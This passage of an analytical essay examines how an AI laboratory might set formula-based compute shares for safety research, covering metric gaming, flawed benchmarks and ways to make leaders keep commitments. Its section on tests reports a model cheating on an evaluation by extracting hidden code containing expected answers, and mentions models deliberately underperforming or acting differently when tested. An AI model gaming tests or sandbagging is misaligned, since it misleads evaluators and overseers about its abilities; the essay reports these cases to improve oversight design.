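The best weight is then 0.5, with an error of 0.375, so opposed interests don't make an indicator trustworthy.

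The model also assumes that a one-unit shortage is as bad as a one-unit excess. For safety research, a shortage while an AI model is dangerous could be much worse than some idle chips. The laboratory can allow for this by setting the constant higher or combining the formula with a floor.

Another assumption is that the committee knows how much need and gaming ability vary, but a new laboratory will know neither. Starting with a low weight is safer when the committee doesn't know how easily staff can game the indicator. At a weight of 0.33, the error is 0.46 if the standard deviation of gaming ability is 1, and 0.56 if it is 3. At a weight of 0.59, the error is 0.29 if the standard deviation is 1, but 1.26 if it is 3, which is worse than the error from a fixed share.

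### Thresholds and smooth formulas

Frankel and Kartik consider only formulas in which each extra point on the indicator changes the share by the same amount. A laboratory might prefer a threshold, such as 5 more units for safety research if the indicator passes a stated level. A threshold is easier to explain, but a tiny change in the indicator can then move all 5 units.

Suppose a safety team has a gaming ability of 1. Each quarter, its honest reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-point range centred on the threshold. Inflating the reading by *g* points costs *g*²/2 units, so the team will inflate it by up to about 3.2 points to gain 5 units. It will do this in about 16 percent of quarters, at an average cost of 0.26 units across all quarters.

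A smooth formula that spread the same 5 units over the 20 points would allocate 0.25 units per point. The team would then inflate its reading by 0.25 points every quarter, using effort worth 0.03 units. The threshold therefore wastes about eight times as much effort.

A threshold does make gaming easier for auditors to detect, because gamed readings will cluster just past the line, whereas inflated readings under a smooth formula don't cluster at any particular level. Some decisions, such as whether to pause a training run, also can't be gradual. For those, the laboratory should use an indicator that is hard to manipulate.

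Thresholds are also sensitive to mistakes in the designer's assumptions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning that a pay scheme with only two wage levels works ideally if the model behind it is exactly right, but can perform "quite poorly" if the model is slightly wrong.

Even when the formula has no threshold, if many teams can reach a test's maximum score, their scores no longer show which of them has the greatest need. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple version of this case that making the formula respond less strongly to the score can help, even when all teams are equally good at gaming the test.

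### Using several indicators

Adding a second indicator can greatly reduce the error if staff can't move both at once. Suppose the laboratory uses the failure count, which is as easy to game as before, and a separate score from outside testers. Suppose also that each would equal the team's true need if nobody gamed it.

| Second indicator | Best weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.29 |
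| The same act inflates both indicators | 0.59 in total | 0.29 |
| Separate acts, with each team equally skilled at both | 0.39 each | 0.14 |
| Separate acts that need unrelated skills | 0.42 each | 0.09 |
| Separate acts that need unrelated skills, with skill at gaming the second varying three times as much | 0.50 and 0.24 | 0.16 |

Two scores from the same set of test questions may be no better than one, because training on those questions would improve both. But even an easily gamed indicator can be useful if gaming it takes separate effort from gaming the others and the formula gives it less weight. Frankel and Kartik apply the same reasoning to credit scores, where the length of someone's credit history may be harder to manipulate than the share of their credit they are using, in which case it should get relatively more weight.

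These figures are optimistic because real indicators have errors other than gaming. If the internal count and the outside testers both miss the same kind of deception, no choice of weights will make the formula respond to it. A long list of indicators also gives staff more to argue about when the laboratory writes the rule.

The most useful addition to a formula is often a measure of a neglected task. In the earlier example, a good measure of the search for unknown dangers would let the laboratory reward both searching and fixing, instead of keeping the reward for fixing low to protect the search.

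### Random and secret weights

Staff can't easily concentrate on the indicator that benefits them most if they don't know which one will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues examine this idea by modelling a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer doesn't. They prove that no menu of published linear pay formulas can get the worker to put effort into both tasks whichever one is easier.

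An alternative is to toss a fair coin after the team has chosen how to divide its effort. The toss determines which task receives a weight of β, and the other receives a smaller weight, *k*β. If *k* is zero and β is 1, a team that puts 10 hours into one task receives either 10 or nothing, while a team that splits the hours equally receives 5 for certain. So a team that dislikes risk will spread its effort more evenly.

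If one task costs λ times as much effort per unit as the other, *k* has to be below 1/λ or the team will still ignore the harder task. When *k* is zero and the team works on both tasks, the gap between its efforts on them is

ln(λ)/(*r*β),

where *r* measures how much it dislikes risk. Doubling *r* halves the gap.

Ederer and colleagues find that random weights can beat published ones only if the worker knows something the employer doesn't, the worker is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer strongly values balance. Otherwise the harm from the added risk outweighs the benefit. In a laboratory, small teams probably fit these conditions better than large ones. A safety team that loses half its compute may have to abandon an experiment. A large capability division can offset a bad quarter with a good one, so it can keep concentrating on whichever indicator is easier to move.

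Random weights don't have to be secret. The laboratory can publish both possible formulas and choose between them by a public random draw once the quarter's readings are final. Anyone can then check that it followed the rule.

If the laboratory keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't tell whether leaders chose them in advance. Suppose the test results imply 12 units for safety research and the incident count implies 6. Leaders who want the chips elsewhere can look at both figures and then announce that only the incident count mattered. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) analyse subjective weights on objective measures in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, and treat a firm's incentive to go back on its word as a central problem. Secret weights may also leak to teams with friends on the compute committee, giving those teams the advantage the rule was supposed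 to remove.

The laboratory could deposit the weights with an outside auditor before the quarter begins and have the auditor publish them after it ends. Teams would not know the weights while they worked, but everyone could check the result later. The laboratory would have to change the weights unpredictably each quarter, or teams would know them after the first one.

Even an honest draw can select the wrong indicator in a dangerous quarter. In the example, the draw would give safety research either 12 units or 6, whatever the need. A floor of 10 units would change those amounts to 12 or 10. Teams would gain less from balancing their effort, but an unlucky draw could no longer halve the safety budget.

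## Testing whether an indicator can be manipulated

The right weight for an indicator depends on how easily staff can manipulate it. A laboratory that has never used that indicator to set budgets won't know this, but it can find out a good deal before any compute depends on the indicator.

### Who gains from each indicator

The table assumes that the imaginary laboratory gives safety research more compute when an indicator suggests more danger or more output. For the indicator that measures hours used, it assumes that any team can lose hours it leaves idle.

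| Indicator | Who gains from a higher reading | Who gains from a lower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Safety team | Capability team |
| Failure rate on safety tests | Safety team | Capability team, and product teams waiting to release the model |
| Serious incidents | Safety team | The team whose model or product caused them |
| Hours used | The team that holds the hours | Teams that would receive the idle hours |
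| Safety papers | Safety team | Capability team, though it can't easily stop a paper |
| Forecast of risk | Safety team | Capability and product teams |

In four of the six rows, the safety team gains from reporting more danger, and it can do so without lying. Suppose the laboratory's monitors flag 40 odd events in a quarter, of which 10 are clearly serious, 20 are clearly minor and 10 could go either way. The safety team could honestly count 20 serious incidents, and the product teams 10. If the formula adds one unit of compute for every five incidents, the two counts lead to allocations that differ by 2 units.

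A capability team normally wants high scores, because they attract customers and investors. If higher capability triggers a larger safety share, the team also has a reason to want low ones. It can get both by announcing a model with the score from its best set-up and giving the compute committee the score from a plainer one. The laboratory can prevent this by basing the formula on the highest score it has reported to anyone for that model.

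The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting minimum compute shares as measured capability changes, and it expects the same problem between companies and regulators. It recommends that the capability measure include some private benchmarks and that outsiders test companies' internal models.

The safety team's interest reverses if the formula rewards it for reducing failures. Both teams then want a low failure rate, and nobody competing for compute gains by finding a fault. Teams with conflicting interests at least have a reason to expose each other's tricks, so a formula that makes everyone want the same reading needs the most outside checking.

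Forecasts of risk are especially hard to check, because it may be years before anyone knows whether they were right. Suspicion of manipulation can also make them less useful. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers could base decisions on prices in a market that predicted future events. The managers relied too little on the prices when the market contained manipulators, and suspecting manipulation led them to worse policies even when there was none. If capability staff believe that the safety team inflates its forecasts, the laboratory may ignore an honest warning.

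### Two tests with more than one answer

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

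Suppose the imaginary laboratory gives safety research one more unit of compute each time the horizon doubles. The last column compares the results with METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Extra units for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.7 |
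| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | at least 4.6 |

Each team could defend the treatment that suits its budget. The capability team could argue that a model that breaks the rules hasn't done the task. The safety team could argue that finding a hidden answer is exactly the kind of skill to worry about. Even if they agree on the standard method, the interval from 5 to 40 hours still covers three doublings, or 3 units of compute.

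METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was testing. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be about confidentiality and says it didn't affect the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

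Models may also underperform deliberately or behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. A formula that automatically reduced compute for safety research as incidents fell could do so when that research was most needed.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much a score can depend on the harness. The harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

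The score also depends on how much reasoning testers ask for. With the standard harness, it was 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With OpenAI's features, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting. If safety research received one unit for every 10 points, it could get from 1.75 to about 10 units, depending on the testers' choice of setup and effort level.

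ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. That is sensible for a ranking, but a laboratory judging danger should probably care more about what a model can do with the features its developer gives it. OpenAI made a similar argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by preserving its reasoning and summarising its history. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

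People can also mix up scores from the two harnesses by accident. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. Under the same formula, safety research would get 9.2 more units from that comparison, but 5.5 more from the like-for-like rise to 62.7 percent.

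The laboratory should therefore write down the harness, the effort setting and how it will treat cheating before running the test. If it later changes the set-up, it should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one quarter, so that it can tell changes in the model from changes in the test.

### Selected results and faulty questions

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

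Reporting the highest-scoring of several versions raises a team's score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 3 versions will on average score about 8 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A capability team that wanted a low score could report its lowest-scoring version.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, without allowing retractions, and limiting how many versions a company can test privately at once, perhaps to three. Some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. That is a reason to read their criticism with some care, but picking the best result gives a statistical advantage regardless of their interests.

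They also trained a model on different amounts of data from the website. The model's win rate on a related test was 23.5 percent with none of this data and 49.9 percent when it made up 70 percent of the training mix. The imaginary laboratory's capability staff might get a similar improvement on the safety test if they could see past questions.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software problems and checks their solutions automatically. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's older models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, and the best models had already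 reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions, presumably from training data. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and the total didn't show the size of either effect. OpenAI had also chosen problems that a model often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is likely to miss ones that are too lenient.

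OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test on which leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent over eight months. It later audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

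### Hospital codes and poverty scores

Governments used formulas like these long before AI laboratories existed, and economists have been able to compare behaviour before and after a formula changed.

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each category of diagnosis. Many categories come in pairs, with a higher price for patients who have complications. Until 1988, hospitals automatically received the higher price for patients aged 70 or over. When Medicare dropped the age rule, the gap between the two prices widened, by more for some diagnoses than for others. The reform caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) uses the differences between diagnoses to study how hospitals responded.

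Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that they admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively. Some of the new codes may have been accurate, since hospitals had little reason to record an older patient's complications when age alone had earned the higher price. But the codes changed much more than the care did, and Dafny could show this only because she had data on both.

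In Colombia, local officials interviewed households and gave each a poverty score, and families below a cutoff qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that a sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared at the cutoff around the time officials learned the formula, with far more families just below it than just above. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were changing scores to win votes.

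*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the Colombian study and puts the amount involved at 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget. It also quotes the study's anecdotes of families hiding their belongings, and borrowing and lending children.

### Paying people in Kenya to game a formula

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limits. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to test whether a formula would work better if its designers measured in advance how easily people could change each habit.

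The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. Then they paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit for a week, for example by offering 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. Each extra US cent per action increased the number of texts sent by about 24 a week, but the number of people called during working hours by only 0.5. The researchers also asked focus groups for the best ways to change each habit and discussed these with every participant, to imitate what people would learn over a longer period.

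Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like members of a particular group, such as high earners. Only some participants saw the formula. The standard formula used only the original records, while the robust formula also accounted for how easily people could change each habit. Changing the number of outgoing calls was about 17 times as hard as changing the number of texts. The robust formula for income therefore gave outgoing texts 73 percent less weight than the standard one did, and calls only 13 percent less.

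The table shows the typical error in the payments, combining formulas for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The standard formula was slightly better until people had a reason to game it. Once they could see the formula, the robust one's error was 13 percent smaller. The revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), estimates that disclosure made the standard formula 23 percent worse and the robust one 9.3 percent worse, so changing "proof" to "robust" in the title seems fair. The 9.3 percent figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

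Neither formula predicted income well, since phone habits explained only about 2 percent of its variation. The participants could also earn only a few dollars a week, while a research team may be competing for chips worth millions. The experiment gives stronger support for measuring how easily people can change an indicator than for expecting any particular size of improvement.

### Trying to move the indicator on purpose

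Before the imaginary laboratory adopts its formula of one unit of compute for every 4 points of failures on a safety test, it can pay people to manipulate the result, as the researchers did in Kenya. It could give several small groups a copy of the model that it won't release, and ask them to change the failure rate without changing how safe the model is. Some groups should try to raise the rate and others to lower it, because one may be much easier than the other.

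In the earlier model of gaming, a team inflates its reading by its gaming ability multiplied by the reward per point. If the laboratory offers 0.5 units of compute per point and five groups move the reading by 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 points, their gaming abilities are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8. A spread this wide is a reason to give the indicator a low weight. The laboratory should also run the test with every harness and effort setting that its rules allow, since teams can change settings very easily.

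A cheaper way is to ask people to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The manipulation costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, though they were too low overall. Even rough estimates can help a lot. In a simulation designed to show how standard methods fail, a formula based on the correct costs had a squared error of 1.9. With costs double their correct values and some detail missing, the error was 10.8, while a formula that ignored manipulation had an error of almost 4,000.

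A trial like this misses any trick the groups don't think of. The groups have a few weeks and a small prize, while the real teams will have years and much more to gain. The laboratory can narrow this difference by telling the groups every trick it already knows and by repeating the trial when new AI tools make it easier to game the indicator.

The laboratory should also run the indicator for two quarters without letting it affect anyone's compute, and publish each reading with the share the formula would have produced. This would show how much the reading varies without manipulation. If two identical runs of the test differ by 4 points, chance alone can shift a whole unit of compute.

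However, a trial without consequences shows very little about gaming. In Kenya, such a trial would have favoured the standard formula, which performed worse once people had a reason to manipulate it. Staff may also start manipulating the indicator during the trial if they expect the reading to matter later. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey. The laboratory can guard against this by also calculating a baseline from records that predate the plan.

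### Checking the indicator once it affects compute

After the formula takes effect, the laboratory needs a second measure that the competing teams can't control. Outside testers could examine the same models each quarter with questions that nobody at the laboratory has seen. Comparing the changes in the two failure rates is more informative than comparing their levels, because the tests may differ in difficulty. If the internal rate falls from 20 to 12 percent while the outside rate falls only from 24 to 23, 7 of the 8 percentage points of internal improvement need an explanation.

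The explanation may be innocent, since the model could have improved mainly on the dangers that the internal test covers. For incidents, the laboratory could check beyond the assigned labels, as Dafny did, by having outsiders grade a random sample of the original logs without seeing how staff classified them.

Both measures can miss the same danger, and outside testers may depend on the laboratory for access or income. Secret questions don't always help either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the benchmarks private made scores match customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The paper presents this result as a source of hypotheses, and a simulation provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

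If the formula has a cutoff, the laboratory can check whether readings cluster on one side of it. Four quarterly readings a year are too few for this, but incident grades may provide hundreds. Suppose staff grade each incident from 0 to 100, and a grade of 70 or more counts as serious. In one quarter, 33 incidents score 65 to 69 and only 7 score 70 to 74. If an incident were equally likely to fall in either range, at least 33 of the 40 would fall in the lower range by chance about once in 47,000 quarters. Too many grades just below 70 would suggest that product teams were lowering them, and too many just above would suggest that the safety team was raising them.

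Graders also tend to choose round numbers, so the laboratory should compare the pattern with grades from before the cutoff mattered, as Camacho and Conover did in Colombia. This check misses teams that push their readings well past the cutoff. The clusters may also cancel out if the two sides manipulate different incidents in opposite directions.

The laboratory should decide in advance when to stop using an indicator, because whoever benefits from it will later argue for one more quarter. For example, it could retire the safety test if any of these happens:

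- the changes in the internal and outside failure rates differ by more than 4 points in two consecutive quarters
- an audit finds that more than 10 percent of the questions are broken
- two set-ups that the rule allows produce safety shares more than 2 units apart.

These limits are only illustrations, but METR's time horizons would fail the third under the formula in the earlier table, and both coding benchmarks would fail the second. Requiring two consecutive failures in the first test reduces false alarms. If a sound indicator has a 5 percent chance of failing in any quarter, a single-failure rule would retire it within eight quarters about a third of the time. Requiring two in a row cuts that to less than 2 percent, provided the errors are unrelated, but it can let a distorted indicator affect budgets for an extra quarter. The test would also miss a slow drift that never exceeds 4 points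 in a quarter, so the laboratory should compare the total change over a year as well.

Teams can also manipulate the retirement of an indicator. Suppose the formula currently gives safety research 12 units, and this share returns to 8 if the indicator fails. Capability staff would then gain 4 units by leaking the test questions and making the indicator useless. They would usually gain much less if the share were instead set to its average over the last four quarters in which the indicator passed its checks.

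Any replacement indicator should go through the same trials before it is used to allocate compute. When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, it had already checked the test for leaked answers and found few. But most of the faults it found later were in the instructions and the grading.

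## Keeping the commitment when leaders want to break it

Even if a laboratory chooses sound indicators and defines safety work strictly, its leaders can still drop the rule when a rival releases a stronger model. The first version of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, from September 2023, included a small rule of this kind, which was to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do when testing whether it is dangerous). According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the figure with a more general requirement 13 months later. It explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. That may well be true, but the company did not need anyone outside it to agree to the change.

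### Why a team can't sue its own company

A court will usually hear a customer's claim against a supplier that delivers late, but if one division of a company delivers late to another, the court will normally refuse to hear the case and leave it to headquarters. Oliver Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, calls this forbearance. He argues that courts hold back because the people inside the company know more about the dispute than a judge could learn, and because managers would lose much of their authority if subordinates could appeal to a court.

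A safety team that receives 4 units of compute instead of the promised 10 can complain only to the people who broke the promise or to the board above them.

Putting the head of safety in charge of the hours helps less than it seems to. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so subordinates have authority only while the boss allows it. Delegation can still work, but only if the boss would lose more by overruling subordinates than by accepting their decisions.

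### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose the leaders of the imaginary laboratory are thinking of taking compute from safety research this quarter. Let *G* be what they gain from doing it once. Let *V* be the net loss in every later quarter, because safety researchers leave, recruits want more money and other teams stop believing promises. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that leaders give to the next quarter compared with this one. The future losses add up to

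*dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + … = *dV*/(1 − *d*).

Leaders will keep the promise if *G* is no larger than this sum.

The limit is 19*V* when *d* is 0.95, but only 2.3*V* when *d* is 0.7. If the compute is worth 5 to the leaders and they would lose 1 in each later quarter by breaking the promise, they will keep it when *d* is 0.95 and break it when *d* is 0.7.

The weight *d* depends on leaders' patience and on how likely they think it is that the race will continue and they will keep their jobs. If leaders whose *d* is normally 0.95 come to believe there is a 26 percent chance each quarter that the race will end or they will lose their jobs, their *d* falls to about 0.7. The race also makes extra compute more valuable, so *G* rises while the limit falls. Keeping a promise for three quiet years is therefore weak evidence about what leaders will do in a race.

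The formula assumes that people discover the breach by the next quarter. If discovery takes a year, leaders can take the compute four times before they face any consequences, and the limit on each quarter's gain becomes *d*⁴*V*/(1 − *d*⁴).

| Weight on the next quarter | Limit if people find out next quarter | Limit if they find out after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19*V* | 4.4*V* |
| 0.85 | 5.7*V* | 1.1*V* |
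| 0.7 | 2.3*V* | 0.3*V* |

If the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether a breach has happened, as with OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, *V* may never arrive.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy point out that what leaders know also affects how tempted they are. Suppose that taking the compute would gain them 2 in most quarters, but 12 in one quarter out of ten, when the safety team has nothing urgent to run. Leaders who can't tell the quarters apart expect to gain 3. If the limit is 9.5, they will leave the compute alone, but leaders who can recognise the high-gain quarter will take it then. This is an argument for sending detailed logs of safety experiments to an auditor and only the totals to the compute committee.

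An immediate penalty *C* changes the condition to

*G* ≤ *C* + *dV*/(1 − *d*).

Leaders don't discount the penalty *C*, so it deters them equally in calm times and in a race. In the example with a *G* of 5 and a *V* of 1, a penalty of about 2.7 is enough to make leaders keep the promise when *d* is 0.7. Boards, laws, auditors and contracts can all add to *C* or make discovery faster, but they differ in how much they add and in who can waive the penalty.

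### Boards and trustees

Anthropic has an unusual check on its leaders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says special shares would let the trust elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that under the company's planned share structure, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but can't itself dismiss the chief executive. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

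The trust has little direct say over the rules, however. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer must also oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy, which is the closest thing in the document to a safety budget but doesn't include an amount.

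The trust has a veto only when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. A laboratory could require the same two approvals before cutting safety research's share. Leaders would then have to explain the cut to people who gain nothing from it, and might have to wait weeks for an answer.

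A veto adds little protection if its holders think as the leaders do or if the leaders can bypass them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Leaders can override an adviser without consequence unless the adviser can object to someone with power over the leaders.

### What the law covers

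California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage that risk. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

| Measure | What it asks for | Compute for safety research |
|---|---|---|
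| California's SB 53 | a published framework that the developer must follow, incident reports and no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | no minimum |
| New York's RAISE Act | a published framework and incident reports | no minimum |
| White House accord, September 2026 | internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent committee, all voluntary | no minimum |
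| Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators | monitoring of measurements like its estimate of safety's share of research compute | a measurement but no minimum |

The National reports that the White House billed the accord as morally binding. None of the four measures would stop a company from halving its safety research.

A laboratory could use SB 53 to bind itself by writing a compute floor into its published framework. Leaders who ignored the floor would then be breaking the law. But they could change the framework, as long as they published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so the law might not cover a floor in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

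The penalty is also small compared with the cost of the compute. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, 5 percent of its compute for one quarter would cost about $224 million. Even if a court counted every day of the quarter as a separate violation, the fines could reach only about $90 million.

A company that misleads its investors can owe far more under securities law. That law works best against false statements of fact, such as "Safety research used 10 percent of our compute last year." A promise about next year is a false statement only if the company didn't mean to keep it, which is hard to prove. Investors also have to show that they lost money, and the share price may rise if leaders move chips from safety research to a popular product. Consumer law has a similar weakness, because regulators look for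 deception that affects what people buy, and few customers choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission against shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, not the people the mission is supposed to benefit.

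A statute that set a minimum share for safety would be much stronger, since one company's leaders can't repeal it. Regulators would need to see how companies use their chips. Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules about large training runs, but enforcing a safety minimum would also require someone to decide what the runs are for.

### Auditors and contracts

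In its policy, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, covering whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether the results were safe. That limitation is serious when judging a model's danger but minor for a compute floor, because checking whether safety research received 10 percent of the hours is mostly counting, once someone has settled what qualifies as safety research. The yearly schedule is a bigger problem, since at a *d* of 0.7 it lowers the limit from 2.3*V* to 0.3*V*. A laboratory that is serious about its floor should have the hours counted every quarter.

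The rules for choosing outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports would also suit a compute auditor. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic picks them, but the trust has to approve the choice. A full review is required when a report covers a model able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the trust can also require an outside review, public or private, of all or part of any report. Before that change, Williams and Freund objected in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company set its own goals, judged its own progress and faced independent review only under narrow conditions.

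A contract with an outsider avoids forbearance. If the imaginary laboratory contracts to give an independent safety institute 10 units of compute a quarter and then withholds them, the institute can sue. Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the likely harm, so the contract should set damages close to what the institute would pay to rent the same compute elsewhere.

The institute may still choose not to sue, because it also needs the laboratory's permission to study the laboratory's newest models. The laboratory, for its part, can't easily hand its most secret experiments to another organisation. A contract therefore suits part of the share better than all of it. If 4 units were under contract and 6 were kept inside, leaders who took all 6 would still leave safety research with 4.

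### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged in its policy to stop training stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. The board approved the change unanimously, according to a Slashdot summary of TIME's report.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act. A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the formula, *G* had risen.

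Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict commitment had begun to encourage people to manipulate the measurement instead of the decision. A constant compute floor avoids this problem because it has no threshold to cross, but a floor that changes at a milestone does not avoid it.

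Karnofsky also thinks that the old policy worked mostly by getting people to cooperate on public goals, rather than by threatening a pause. He cites Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Many departments with other priorities helped build the defences because they knew that the goal was public and that leaders supported it. The new policy is meant to keep this effect through a published roadmap of safety goals. The company grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as binding, so the policy depends on embarrassment and annoyed managers, which *V* represents.

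Critics accept parts of this argument but still object. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its word later. But he argues that people had relied on the pledge, and that dropping it makes it harder to trust Anthropic or to reach agreements between laboratories. Oliver Habryka, quoted in the same piece, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. Habryka also considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it.

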